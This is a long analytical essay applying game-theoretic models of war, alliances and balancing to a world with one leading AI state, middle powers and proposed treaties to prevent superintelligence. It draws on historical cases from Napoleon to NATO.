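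Gallop's model assumes that the winner of a war between two states also sets the policy for the third, which is a weakness when the model is applied to AI. If the middle power defeated the second power, the leader would have no obvious reason to obey a strict limit on its own AI. The assumption fits better if the war is over a chokepoint. A state that captured most of the world's advanced chip factories could restrict everyone's computing power, even that of states that had stayed out of the war.

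War is also rare in the model. Gallop tried almost 6.9 million combinations of strengths, costs and aims, and only about 1.1 percent led to war. War was generally more common when the states' aims were further apart, and less common when their strengths were more unequal. If allies fight better together than their separate strengths imply, war is even rarer, but the wars that do happen involve more states.

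### When the states are dividing something

Gallop also shows that three states dividing a good can always find a peaceful split. In the running example with m = 2, one such split gives the leader 0.55, the second power 0.34 and the middle power 0.11, in proportion to the squares of their strengths. If any two of them fought over their combined share, each could expect to win only what it already had, minus its losses from the war. For example, the leader and the second power together hold 0.89. The leader would win all of it with probability 0.62, for an expected value of 0.55 before losses. A division is easier to settle than a rule because each state has its own share that can be adjusted, while a rule is a single number that all three must accept.

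This assumes that each state fights for itself. If two states can combine and make a binding agreement about the spoils, a peaceful split may not exist, although the states always settle in Krainin's three-player model, which also has alliances. With m = 2 and a war cost of 0.05 for each state that fights, the second power and the middle power could together expect 0.50 from attacking the leader. The leader and the middle power could together expect 0.68, and the leader and the second power 0.84. Each state belongs to two of these pairs, so satisfying every pair would take half the sum of the three figures, which is slightly more than the whole prize. If the cost rose to 0.06, a peaceful split would exist again.

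Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, studies this problem among groups within a society and reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Gallop. People can divide by class, religion, region and so on, and any of these groups might fight the rest. If only one group threatens to fight, society can arrange payments that leave everyone better off than fighting would. But it may not be able to buy off every group at once.

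Suppose a society has ten groups of equal size, and the burden of fighting rises with the square of each person's effort. A group that fought the other nine together would win one time in four, because its members would share the prize among fewer people and would therefore fight harder. After subtracting the burden of that effort, it could expect the equivalent of about 0.16 of the prize. All ten groups would need at least that much to stay peaceful, which adds up to about 1.6 times the whole prize.

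Ray finds that groups can avoid this if the prize is a public good, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full. Each member of a small group then gains no more than each member of a large group would, so the small group has no extra reason to fight hard. *Groups in conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2022) gives oil as an example of a private prize and political and civil rights as an example of a public one.

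The two models disagree partly because Ray lets the winners compensate the losers, whereas Gallop's states bargain over the policy alone. In the negotiation over AI limits, if nobody would join another state's war, the three powers can settle without payments only when war costs each of them at least 0.25. With payments, a cost of about 0.13 is enough. They would adopt the second power's preferred limit of 0.3, and the second and third powers would compensate the leader for accepting it, with the second paying most of the money.

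The historical evidence does not clearly show whether disputes over territory or disputes over policy are more peaceful. Gallop (2015), in *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory*, extends the model to more than two states and finds that disputes over territory are then significantly more peaceful than disputes over policy. But Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, compared real disputes over territory with those over policy and over who governs, and generally found that territory made war more likely. Gallop's result concerns only disputes among three or more states, so theirs does not refute it, but it suggests that governments often refuse to treat land as something they can divide and trade.

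### Is an AI settlement a rule or a division?

An agreement about AI would probably include both shared rules and things that states can divide. A ban on superintelligence is a shared rule, because every country lives with the consequences whether the ban succeeds or fails. States can divide access to frontier models, supplies of chips and the income from AI. Forethought wants middle powers to demand guaranteed access, which is also divisible and, on Gallop's account, should be easier to settle than a ban.

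Instead of agreeing on a single rule, negotiators could try to divide computing power by giving each state its own quota. This would work if governments mainly wanted a fair share, but not for a government that feared anyone losing control of a very powerful AI. A large quota for the leader would endanger that government however large its own quota was.

They could also offer the leader trade or technology in return for accepting a strict limit. But Ray points out that people may not accept any compensation for giving up some public goods, such as the dominance of their religion. A government that believed uncontrolled AI might kill its citizens could be just as unwilling to accept compensation for agreeing to a loose limit. A leader that expected a decisive strategic advantage might demand more for accepting a strict limit than everyone else could offer. Compensation is therefore most likely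 to work when governments have moderate expectations of AI.

### War on two fronts

Even when states can divide what they are fighting over, one war may start another. Nakao (2020), in *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, models a central state that has a separate dispute with a rival on each side. The rivals are too far apart to fight each other. If neither dispute affects the other and everyone is fully informed, both end peacefully. But if the outcome on one front changes the balance of power on the other, uncertainty about one rival can lead to war with both.

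Suppose the leader is the central state and is already at war with the middle power. It has sent 20 of its 45 against the middle power's 20 and kept 25 facing the second power. If the second power attacks now, it has a 66 percent chance of winning at m = 2. If it waits and the leader wins the first war, the leader can turn all 45 against it, and the second power's chance falls to 38 percent. Even if its chance stays at 66 percent when the leader loses, waiting gives it an average chance of only 52 percent. The second power therefore attacks at once, even though it has no alliance with the middle power and no interest in that war.

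Nakao compares this to the Napoleonic Wars. France had been fighting a costly war in Spain and Portugal since 1808, and Russia began to challenge it in 1810, while many French troops were tied down there.

The central state can make the same calculation and strike first. In another version of the model, it makes one rival an offer that the rival will refuse, because a quick victory would free its forces for the other front. With the forces in the example, fighting the middle power would raise the leader's average chance against the second power from 34 to 48 percent. If each dispute is over a prize worth 1 and each side loses 0.05 from fighting, whoever wins, then under Nakao's simplest assumptions the leader gains by attacking when the first war has more than about a 70 percent chance of ending before the second power is ready. Nakao's example is Germany in 1914, which attacked France in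 the hope of defeating it before Russia could mobilise.

By this logic, an AI leader would be most tempted to start a war if it could defeat one follower quickly and the others needed time to respond. Cyber-attacks might give it that speed. But if the leader then had to occupy the defeated country, it would free fewer of its forces than it does in the model.

### Talking in front of a third state

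A third state also changes what the others can believe. Rivals have reason to bluff, so they have little reason to trust each other's words alone. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager, 2015) shows that a third party's statements of support for a weaker partner can be credible, even in private.

The partner reacts to the promise by demanding more, which makes war more likely. A third party that did not intend to fight would not want to encourage this, because if war came it would have to abandon its partner or fight anyway. The promise is therefore evidence that the third party does intend to fight. Trager gives the example of American support for full Taiwanese independence, which might lead Taiwan to take steps that provoke a Chinese attack. Chinese officials would be right to take such a promise seriously even if they learned of it privately.

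This works only if the third party wants similar things to its partner and is strong, but not too strong. Suppose the leader promises to help the middle power against the second power, and war would reduce even a determined second power's payoff by 0.15. A leader with a strength of 45 would give the middle power's side a 78 percent chance of winning at m = 2. A determined second power would still expect a payoff of about 0.07 from fighting, so the promise carries a real risk of war.

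If the leader had a strength of 70, the second power would expect a negative payoff from fighting both states. It would concede everything if it believed the promise, so the leader could safely make the promise without intending to fight. The second power would therefore have no reason to believe it. In Trager's model, a stronger third party can make war more likely because its opponents can't tell which of its promises are serious. An AI leader far ahead of everyone else might also struggle to get others to believe its promises.

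States that want a third party's approval have the opposite problem, because they may need to look less willing to fight than they are. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* (Wolford 2020) models a state that can avoid diplomatic opposition by showing a supporter that it is restrained, but the same display may fail to convince its enemy that it will fight. In the model, the threat of opposition discourages risky bluffs if opposition would add only slightly to the state's losses from war. But if opposition would add greatly to those losses, a state that is willing to fight may hide this to keep its supporters, which raises the risk of war.

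A second power trying to win over cautious middle powers might play down how strongly it would resist the leader's demands. The leader might then demand too much.

A state may also fight mainly to impress a possible ally. *Fighting to Be Friends* (Yoder and Cohen 2025) models a powerful patron that is unsure whether a weaker state would be a reliable ally. The weaker state can prove its reliability by refusing to compromise with the patron's rival. If the alliance is valuable enough, war can follow even when the two warring states know everything about each other.

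In the running example, the leader would offer up to 0.15 for the help of a middle power that would otherwise stay out, which is more than the 0.10 that a war between the middle power and the second power would waste. If the middle power could get the full 0.15 only by fighting, no division of the disputed prize would leave both states better off than war.

Yoder and Cohen argue that this helps explain why China fought the United States in Korea. Stalin doubted that Mao would be a reliable ally, and China's intervention helped convince him. Soviet aid to China then increased dramatically. China also had a more direct reason to intervene, because American troops were approaching its border. But wanting an alliance can also make a state more accommodating. In 1951, Australia accepted generous peace terms for Japan, which it still feared, partly to show the United States that it would be a good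 partner. A middle power that wanted access to the leader's AI might similarly take a harder line with the second power but settle its quarrels with the leader's other allies.

### Are disputes with more parties more dangerous?

Gallop reports that disputes involving threats or uses of military force became wars with probability 0.02 when they had two parties and 0.15 when they had more than two. With exactly three parties, the probability was about 0.10. A common explanation is that an acceptable agreement becomes harder to find as the number of parties grows. Petersen, Vasquez and Wang (2004) set out to test this explanation in *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816—1992*.

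But the same figures could appear even if third parties had no effect. Suppose 1,000 disputes each begin with two states. A hundred are serious and each have a 15 percent chance of becoming a war, while the other 900 each have a 2 percent chance. If other states join all the serious disputes and no others, the war rate will be 15 percent for disputes with several parties and 2 percent for the rest, even though joining did not make war more likely.

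States do seem to join conflicts for reasons related to how serious the conflicts are. *Danger beyond dyads* (2005) strongly supports an earlier finding that major powers draw one another into ongoing conflicts. A war that spreads this way counts as a multiparty dispute, even if two states had decided to fight before any others were involved.

The figures can also understate the good that third parties do. If China decides not to attack Taiwan because it expects the United States to intervene, there may be no dispute to record. In a working paper on why some wars spread, Ruggiero finds that when potential joiners become more reluctant to fight, wars become smaller but attacks become more frequent. Ruggiero also estimates that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to receive Russian support.

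## Will followers combine before a growing lead becomes decisive?

A coalition that could defeat the leader this year may be too weak to do so in five years if the leader grows faster than its rivals. In the running example, the two followers have a combined strength of 55 against the leader's 45. Suppose their strength stays at 55 while AI raises the leader's share of total strength from 45 percent to 60 percent. The table shows the followers' joint prospects at m = 2, with the usual costs of war.

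| Leader's share of all strength | Leader's strength | Followers' joint chance of winning | Most the leader can demand from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 67 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 82.5 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

After subtracting the losses from fighting, a joint war is worth 0.50 of the prize to the followers at the start of the shift in power and 0.21 at the end. Whether they should fight before the shift depends on how fast it happens. In Fearon's model of shifting power, where the current period carries a tenth of the total weight, a leader whose power grows by the full amount in one period cannot prevent war through concessions. Even if it gave the followers the whole prize today, they would get only 0.21 in every later period, for a total value of 0.29. That is less than the 0.50 they would get from fighting now, so they would attack.

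If the leader grows to 60 percent in six equal steps, one per period, it can keep the peace by giving the followers 94 percent of the prize in the first period, falling to 66 percent in the sixth. With five steps, even the whole prize would not be quite enough in the first period. The followers end up equally weak in either case, but slower growth lets the leader compensate them along the way.

### Why each follower waits

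These calculations treat the followers as one state. In practice, stopping the leader would protect every follower, including those that did nothing to help. Suppose ten equal followers could try to halt the leader's growth by withholding supplies. Each follower that takes part loses 0.01 of the prize and raises the chance of success by 9 percentage points. If the attempt fails, the followers together lose another 0.29 of the prize to the leader's demands, or 0.029 each.

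If all ten followers take part, each gains 0.016 on average, after subtracting the 0.01 it gives up to do so. But a single follower's participation adds only 0.09 × 0.029, or less than 0.003, to its own payoff. Each therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others do, so nobody acts.

Two large followers could avoid this problem. With the same total cost and overall chance of success, each would bear a cost of 0.05 and gain about 0.066 from its own participation, so both would act. The incentive to move first rather than wait is therefore strongest for the second power and weakest for small middle powers.

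### Insurance against a shift that may not come

Followers also have to decide whether to combine before they know if the leader will pull further ahead. In *Bargaining, War, and Alliances*, Wagner (2004) treats balancing as insurance against such a shift in power.

In the example, followers who saw a 20 percent chance that the leader would reach 60 percent would jointly give up at most 0.06 of the prize to prevent it. At an 80 percent chance, they would give up as much as 0.23. Governments that think superintelligence is science fiction will give up very little to prevent such a lead.

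Wagner adds that balancing can make bandwagoning more likely. This could happen, for example, if the middle power fears the second power's growth more than the leader's. Suppose it expects the second power to grow from 35 to 60. The leader would then have a 36 percent chance of beating that power alone, or 54 percent with the middle power's help. The middle power might join the leader now, which looks like bandwagoning, to protect itself in case the second power becomes the strongest. A country that expected China to overtake the United States in AI could side with Washington for this reason.

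Wagner also finds that an international system can be stable without any balancing. By contrast, *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries that bargain while their military strength changes, partly at random and partly because of how much they consume. In this model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them.

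The running example suggests one reason patience is dangerous. If states valued each period at 99 percent of the one before, a single period's prize would carry only a hundredth of the total weight. It would therefore be poor compensation for a permanent loss of power, and the leader would need 58 equal steps instead of six to reach 60 percent peacefully.

Krainin and Wiseman find that less patient countries can sustain peace more easily if they are equally strong, or if some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect. An agreement that froze the AI ranking might therefore reduce the danger of war even though it left the leader ahead.

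Unequal growth is harder to manage when the stronger side always wins, as in Niou and Ordeshook's theory of the balance of power. Suppose the leader starts with 45 percent of all strength and grows by 10 percent a year, while the followers grow by 2 percent. Its share passes half during the third year, after which the followers are certain to lose a joint war that they were certain to win before.

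But the middle power also has to survive after the two followers defeat the leader. If they divided the leader's 45 in proportion to their own strength, the second power would have well over half of the total and could then absorb the middle power. To be safe, the middle power would need 30 of that 45, leaving 15 for the second power. The second power might refuse those terms, and the delay would help the leader.

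### Forming an alliance without provoking the leader

A leader that sees a coalition forming may attack before the coalition is ready. But Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of preventive strikes against an expected alliance. They built a three-player model to explain why such strikes are rare.

In each period of the model, two prospective allies try to form an alliance and succeed with probability r. One of them then offers their common enemy, the target, a share of the prize. The target can accept or go to war, and war prevents the alliance if it has not yet formed. Until the alliance forms, the allies can keep the peace with offers generous enough to compensate the target for what it will lose afterwards.

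In the running example, the leader is the target. War against the second power alone is worth 0.57 to it, but war against both followers is worth only 0.35. If the alliance has a 10 percent chance of taking effect in each period, the followers can satisfy the leader by giving it 0.77 of the prize while they wait. Once the alliance is in force, they can cut its share to 0.35. (The allies make the offers in this model, so the leader gets only its reservation value after that.)

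If the chance r that the alliance takes effect in a given period is more than about 21 percent, even the whole prize is too little compensation for the leader, which attacks unless the alliance takes effect first. The probability of war is then 1 − r. It jumps from zero to 0.79 just above the 21 percent threshold, then falls as the alliance becomes faster, reaching 0.05 when r is 0.95. A slow alliance is therefore safe, and a very fast one is fairly safe because the leader rarely has time to stop it. Secrecy has the same effect as speed. France and Russia kept their 1894 alliance secret from Germany, its target.

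Allies can also limit how much they contribute. At r = 0.30, a full alliance would provoke the leader, but one to which the middle power committed only 13 of its 20 would not. Benson and Smith find that allies often do better with a weaker or slower alliance than with one that risks war.

They illustrate this with the reunification of Germany in 1990, when the Soviet Union still had about 400,000 troops in the east. West Germany agreed to cap the united country's army at 370,000, the Western allies accepted a slow Soviet withdrawal and limits on NATO forces in the east, and Germany gave Moscow large loans. In return, the Soviet Union let the whole country join NATO.

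Their contrasting case is Georgia. In April 2008, NATO promised Georgia eventual membership and said it would return to the question in December. Russia invaded in August. Russia had learned from the promise that membership was coming, but Georgia had no protection in the meantime. The case fits the model but doesn't show that the promise caused the war, because the separatist conflicts inside Georgia gave Russia other reasons and opportunities to intervene.

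A growing leader makes the safe, slow route to an alliance less useful. In Benson and Smith's model, the alliance itself is the only source of growth. If the leader also grew for six periods, and the followers kept to a 21 percent chance per period of bringing their alliance into force, there would be about a one-in-four chance that they still had no alliance at the end. By then, even the full alliance would probably lose.

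### What the leader can offer

The leader could try to remove the reason for a coalition. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't agree to rise less. In his basic model, two states bargain over the sources of power as well as the prize. They never go to war over a shift in power, however large or fast, because the rising state can give up enough of its future strength to reassure the other.

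The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of his examples. The United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. The treaty limited the fleets of five countries and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Scrapping a battleship is better evidence of restraint than promising not to use it, since a replacement takes years to build.

An AI leader could scrap chips or accept a cap on computing power, but it could not give up what its researchers knew. Chadefaux thinks this problem matters less than it seems to, because knowledge and morale count mostly in combination with material resources. That is a fair description of AI as long as progress needs many chips. If better algorithms greatly reduced that need, scrapping chips or accepting a cap would do little to reassure the leader's rivals.

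Slowing down is easier to offer and to reverse. It may also tempt the second power to keep racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. In the model, both pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. But under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

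In a simplified version of their model, the winner takes everything and the laggard is sure to lose if it pauses. Racing is then worthwhile for the laggard unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader, confident of winning safely, would pause at a much lower ratio.

Sharing capability has a different problem, which is how much the leader would have to share. Once the leader has grown to 82.5, it would have to raise the followers' combined capability from 55 to 101 to bring its own share back to 45 percent. Helping only one follower would require less sharing and might split the coalition, but it would give the other more reason to fear the leader.

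All these offers are harder to make when there are third parties. In a second model, Chadefaux puts one state between two others that have no dealings with each other. Giving up power to reassure one neighbour also weakens the state against the other, so it may prefer to fight. In the running example, a leader that cut its strength from 45 to 35 to reassure the second power would also reduce its chance of beating the middle power from 0.84 to 0.75. Chadefaux leaves out alliances. The concession could do the state more harm if its neighbours then combined against it, or less if it stopped them from combining.

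Followers would also have to trust the leader's next government. When the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, many on the right and in the army saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him. A president who slowed American AI could face similar, though milder, anger, and a successor could cancel the policy.

*How does uncertainty over a critical asset...* (Feng 2025), an undergraduate thesis, models a rising power, a rival and a smaller state that holds an asset such as Taiwan's chip industry. If the asset matters enough to future power, the rising state prefers to pacify the others, because a war would put too much at risk. An accommodating AI leader might therefore still mean to break its promises later, so its good behaviour in the meantime may reveal little.

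### An agreement among middle powers

Two groups have proposed coalitions to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental work. The first proposal comes from some of the researchers who warned middle powers against the "Vassal's Wager" of trusting a superpower. It is a binding agreement that middle powers could start without any superpower's cooperation, as eva b explained on the web forum LessWrong.

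The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and set a penalty for each, ranging from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as an imminent attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

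The researchers hope that the coalition would attract more members as it grew, because staying outside would become a greater disadvantage. Eventually a superpower might join to isolate its rival, and the rest would follow.

The precedents cited for the trade restrictions include the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These show that many countries can agree to restrict trade in dangerous goods. But the great powers helped create both treaties, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five of them keep their nuclear weapons, so neither is an example of weaker states forcing the strongest to give something up.

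### A coalition led by the two largest powers

The second proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the coalition and form its initial governing council. Other states with power over AI development could join the council later.

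The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading AI chip when the draft appeared, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they could keep improving models without larger training runs.

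Members that found a violation could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project. A version of the treaty text, published by If Anyone Builds It as *Article XII*, bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and says states may have to act pre-emptively. Many governments would dispute that reading, because Article 51 refers to cases where an armed attack occurs.

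MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to seven military alliances between rivals, including the Greek cities that united against Persia, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the Allies of the Second World War. MIRI argues that these coalitions set out to defeat a threat, not just deter it. Some states or companies may want superintelligence too much for deterrence to work, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible.

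The analogy is weakest on timing. Most of these rivals combined when the enemy was already invading or seizing territory. Churchill welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally in June 1941, after Germany had attacked it. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form before the attack, and MIRI concedes that critics could doubt whether the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat. MIRI's list also contains only coalitions that formed, so it can't show how often rivals failed to unite.

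This coalition would include the AI leader instead of opposing it, so it would not need to overpower the leader but would need its consent. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, and they wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November but agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

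### Would enough countries pay?

The middle-power agreement deals with part of the free-rider problem by placing little burden on signatories until enough countries have signed. Around the 20 percent mark, each large signatory may be pivotal, so it cannot assume that the agreement will go ahead without it. Once membership is well above that level, a country can leave without causing a collapse, so the agreement has to rely more on penalties for non-members to discourage countries from leaving.

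To combine, many governments would also have to stop aligning with Washington by default. Brookings observes that middle powers without a framework of their own still fall back on one convened by Washington, despite growing distrust of the United States.

MIRI's coalition has an advantage here, because its two founders are large enough to gain from acting even if they bear most of the cost. But countries outside it could undermine it. In a post on partial adoption, MIRI points out that these countries would be expensive to monitor, might attract researchers from member countries and could undercut companies bound by the rules. It suggests giving members access to shared computing power for safe uses, helping poorer countries with the costs, and banning AI services from countries that refuse to join.

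These measures would work best if the coalition controlled the chokepoints in the supply of chips. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI hardware. A coalition of Europe and India would have much less control, although it would include the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

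### Would the warning come in time?

Suppose the leader's share of total strength rises to 60 percent over six periods. If the followers notice only when it reaches 50 percent, after two periods, and then need four more to organise, their chance of winning a joint war will fall from 0.50 to 0.31 before they act. Agreeing on red lines and penalties beforehand would save some of that time.

How much warning followers would get is uncertain. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice an American takeoff that lasted months or years, but that a sudden jump, perhaps from a breakthrough in algorithms, could take it by surprise. A middle power with weaker intelligence services would be less likely to notice. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. This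 advice would help only if governments found the earlier warning shots convincing.

Even a clear warning creates a difficulty, because it may persuade the leader as well as the followers, making the followers more willing to act but the leader less willing to give in. In the example, a leader that reaches 60 percent can demand 0.29 more, and the followers lose the same amount. If everyone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this, the followers will accept a loss of up to 0.06 to impose sanctions, and the leader will endure a loss of up to 0.06 before it stops. If everyone thinks the chance is 80 percent, both limits rise to 0.23.

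Sanctions can then succeed only if they hurt the leader more than they hurt the followers, or if the followers see a danger that the leader doesn't, which could be extinction. A follower that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would give up far more than 0.29 to stop it. But if the leader came to share that fear, it would want to stop anyway, and the coalition would mainly have to assure it that nobody else would continue.

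Verification is therefore central to MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft agreement allows inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern, and a country that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. MIRI admits that a state might still race to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before being stopped. Other states with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and race too.

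### Could members withstand retaliation?

Members of the middle-power agreement are supposed to impose penalties together, so that the leader's retaliation falls on all of them. But the leader can choose whom to punish. Suppose its tariffs cause one of ten members to lose 0.05 of the prize. If all ten share the loss equally, each loses 0.005. If they don't share it, the targeted member has a strong reason to leave, and the leader can then threaten another. The leader could also offer better terms to the first country that defects.

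The coalition could heavily penalize members for leaving, but a member would then weigh that punishment against the leader's. The Straits Times column warns that smaller countries already depend dangerously on the United States and China and that the two powers' dominance of AI will make this worse. Under the 20 percent rule, the agreement could also take effect while its members' combined economy was smaller than that of the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. The coalition would need more members, or control of something the United States could not replace, to expect to win a long contest of sanctions.

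If the United States and China both led the coalition, most other countries would have little power to retaliate against it. The serious danger would come from one of those two. If either suspected the other of cheating, the remaining members could respond with inspections and sanctions, but sabotage would risk war between nuclear powers.

Middle powers would also have reason to worry if the two founders kept their agreement, because middle powers' safety depends partly on the two largest powers distrusting each other, as in Wagner's earlier model. A middle power that controlled part of the chip supply could ask for a seat on the council before helping the founders build their verification system.

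## How often have states combined against a leader?

In modern Europe, great powers usually combined against a state whose armies came close to dominating the continent. They rarely combined against the leading sea power, and in other parts of the world a single state often ended up dominating the rest. Whether other powers would combine against an AI leader could depend on which of these leaders it most resembles.

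Many scholars have held that states normally combine against a leader. The best known, Kenneth Waltz, argued that states care more about keeping their position than about gaining power, and so prefer the weaker of two coalitions. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) quotes his claim that hegemony (domination by one state) has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". This matters because alliances often determine which great power prevails (Lynch, 2025, *Historical Insights Into Great Power Competition*).

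### Armies and navies

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested Waltz's claim against about five centuries of great-power relations. They separated the European continent, where power rested on armies, from the global maritime system, where it rested on navies and trade. According to Levy's (2022) summary, great powers generally balanced against hegemonic threats in Europe but not at sea.

Even in Europe, being the strongest state was not enough to provoke a coalition. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that great powers systematically opposed land powers that approached hegemony, but not weaker leading land powers. By contrast, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) reports that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when sea power was more concentrated. States also allied with the leading sea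 power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes Levy and Thompson's explanation. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and replace a government. A leading sea power usually has a small army and wants access to markets more than land. Other countries may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion much more. Levy and Thompson cite Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

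Many countries also gain from helping the leading sea power. It can protect an ally against a dangerous neighbour, and it usually has the largest economy and sets the rules for trade. According to *By Land or by Sea* (2025), 90 percent of traded goods by weight still travel by sea, and no state can keep the seas open alone, though a coalition of coastal states can.

This explanation is about threats to great powers. Britain conquered India and much of Africa while the other great powers mostly did not challenge its naval dominance. A middle power should not assume that a leader is harmless to weaker states because no coalition has formed against it.

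### Outside Europe, the leader often won

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence can't show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman and his colleagues therefore assembled eight studies of other times and places. The studies cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome around 200 BCE, Rome's republican constitution, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

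Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours stay independent, as Parthia did from Rome.

They also count a state as balancing only if it acts to check a potential hegemon of the whole system, by finding allies, building up its own strength or copying the leader's methods. They count allying with the potential hegemon against a local enemy as bandwagoning. Stephen Walt, a scholar of alliances, defines balancing as allying against the most threatening state, which may be the local enemy. The same alliance can therefore support opposite conclusions in different studies.

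Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why resistance fails. Each state would like others to take on the burden of resisting, as in the earlier models of free-riding. States may also disagree about which power will become the hegemon, and weakening an old hegemon may help a new one rise. A distant power can seem less dangerous than a slightly weaker neighbour, so the neighbour's enemies help the distant power win.

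An ambitious state can make it even harder for its opponents to combine by rewarding some of them for standing aside. In her chapter on ancient China, Victoria Hui emphasises such divide-and-conquer tactics. The state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals there by 221 BCE.

Europe may have avoided this fate partly through luck. The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that new powers from the edge of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered European politics and restored the balance.

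The eight cases are enough to refute the claim that balance always returns. But because there are only eight and the editors chose them, we can't use them to estimate how often hegemony occurs. A hegemon may also win even when its opponents do combine.

Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, tries to fit both kinds of outcome into one theory. As a state grows stronger, it becomes safer at first, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Past a certain point, its allies start to leave and neutral states turn against it, so more power makes it less safe. Germany, for example, was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887 but less secure. If the state grows so strong that no coalition could beat it, the others give up and join it, and it becomes safer again. Fiammenghi's examples of such strength are Macedonia and Rome.

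In the earlier models where the stronger side always wins, this last threshold is half of all strength. In practice, the threshold is hard to locate before someone crosses it. A theory with two turning points can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so it needs independent estimates of both points.

### Joining the winner for profit

Walt found that threatened states usually balance. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that this finding depends on which states Walt studied. Walt's cases came from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after 1945, and all the states involved faced a serious external threat. A survey limited to threatened states will miss states that join the stronger side to gain something.

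Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losses but often bandwagon to make gains. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when France was already collapsing, and Japan formally allied with Italy and Germany that September. In 1945 Stalin was eager to fight Japan, mainly for a share of the spoils. During the War of the Spanish Succession, Italians who had little attachment to either side began supporting Austria after it won the Battle of Chiari.

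These examples show that profit can motivate an alliance, but not how often it does. They also suggest that much of this bandwagoning comes late. Italy in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1945 joined wars that their allies were already winning, so neither had much effect on who won. An AI leader might likewise attract many partners after its victory looked certain.

Walt did test whether payment wins allies and, according to Schweller, found that superpower aid by itself had relatively little influence on which side Middle Eastern states chose. This is a reason for caution about the earlier calculations of what a middle power's support would cost, because a state that fears one bidder may refuse its money.

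### How the coalitions against Napoleon kept failing

France was at war with much of Europe for most of the years from 1792 to 1815. Its opponents had more resources in total but took more than twenty years to win. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five coalitions led by Britain.

The first coalition against France included Austria, Prussia, Spain and the Netherlands. France introduced mass conscription, overran the Low Countries and the Rhineland, and by the end of 1795 had made peace with Prussia and Spain. Austria gave up in 1797. It joined Russia and the Ottoman Empire in the second coalition, but Tsar Paul fell out with his allies, and Austria made peace after losing the battles of Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800.

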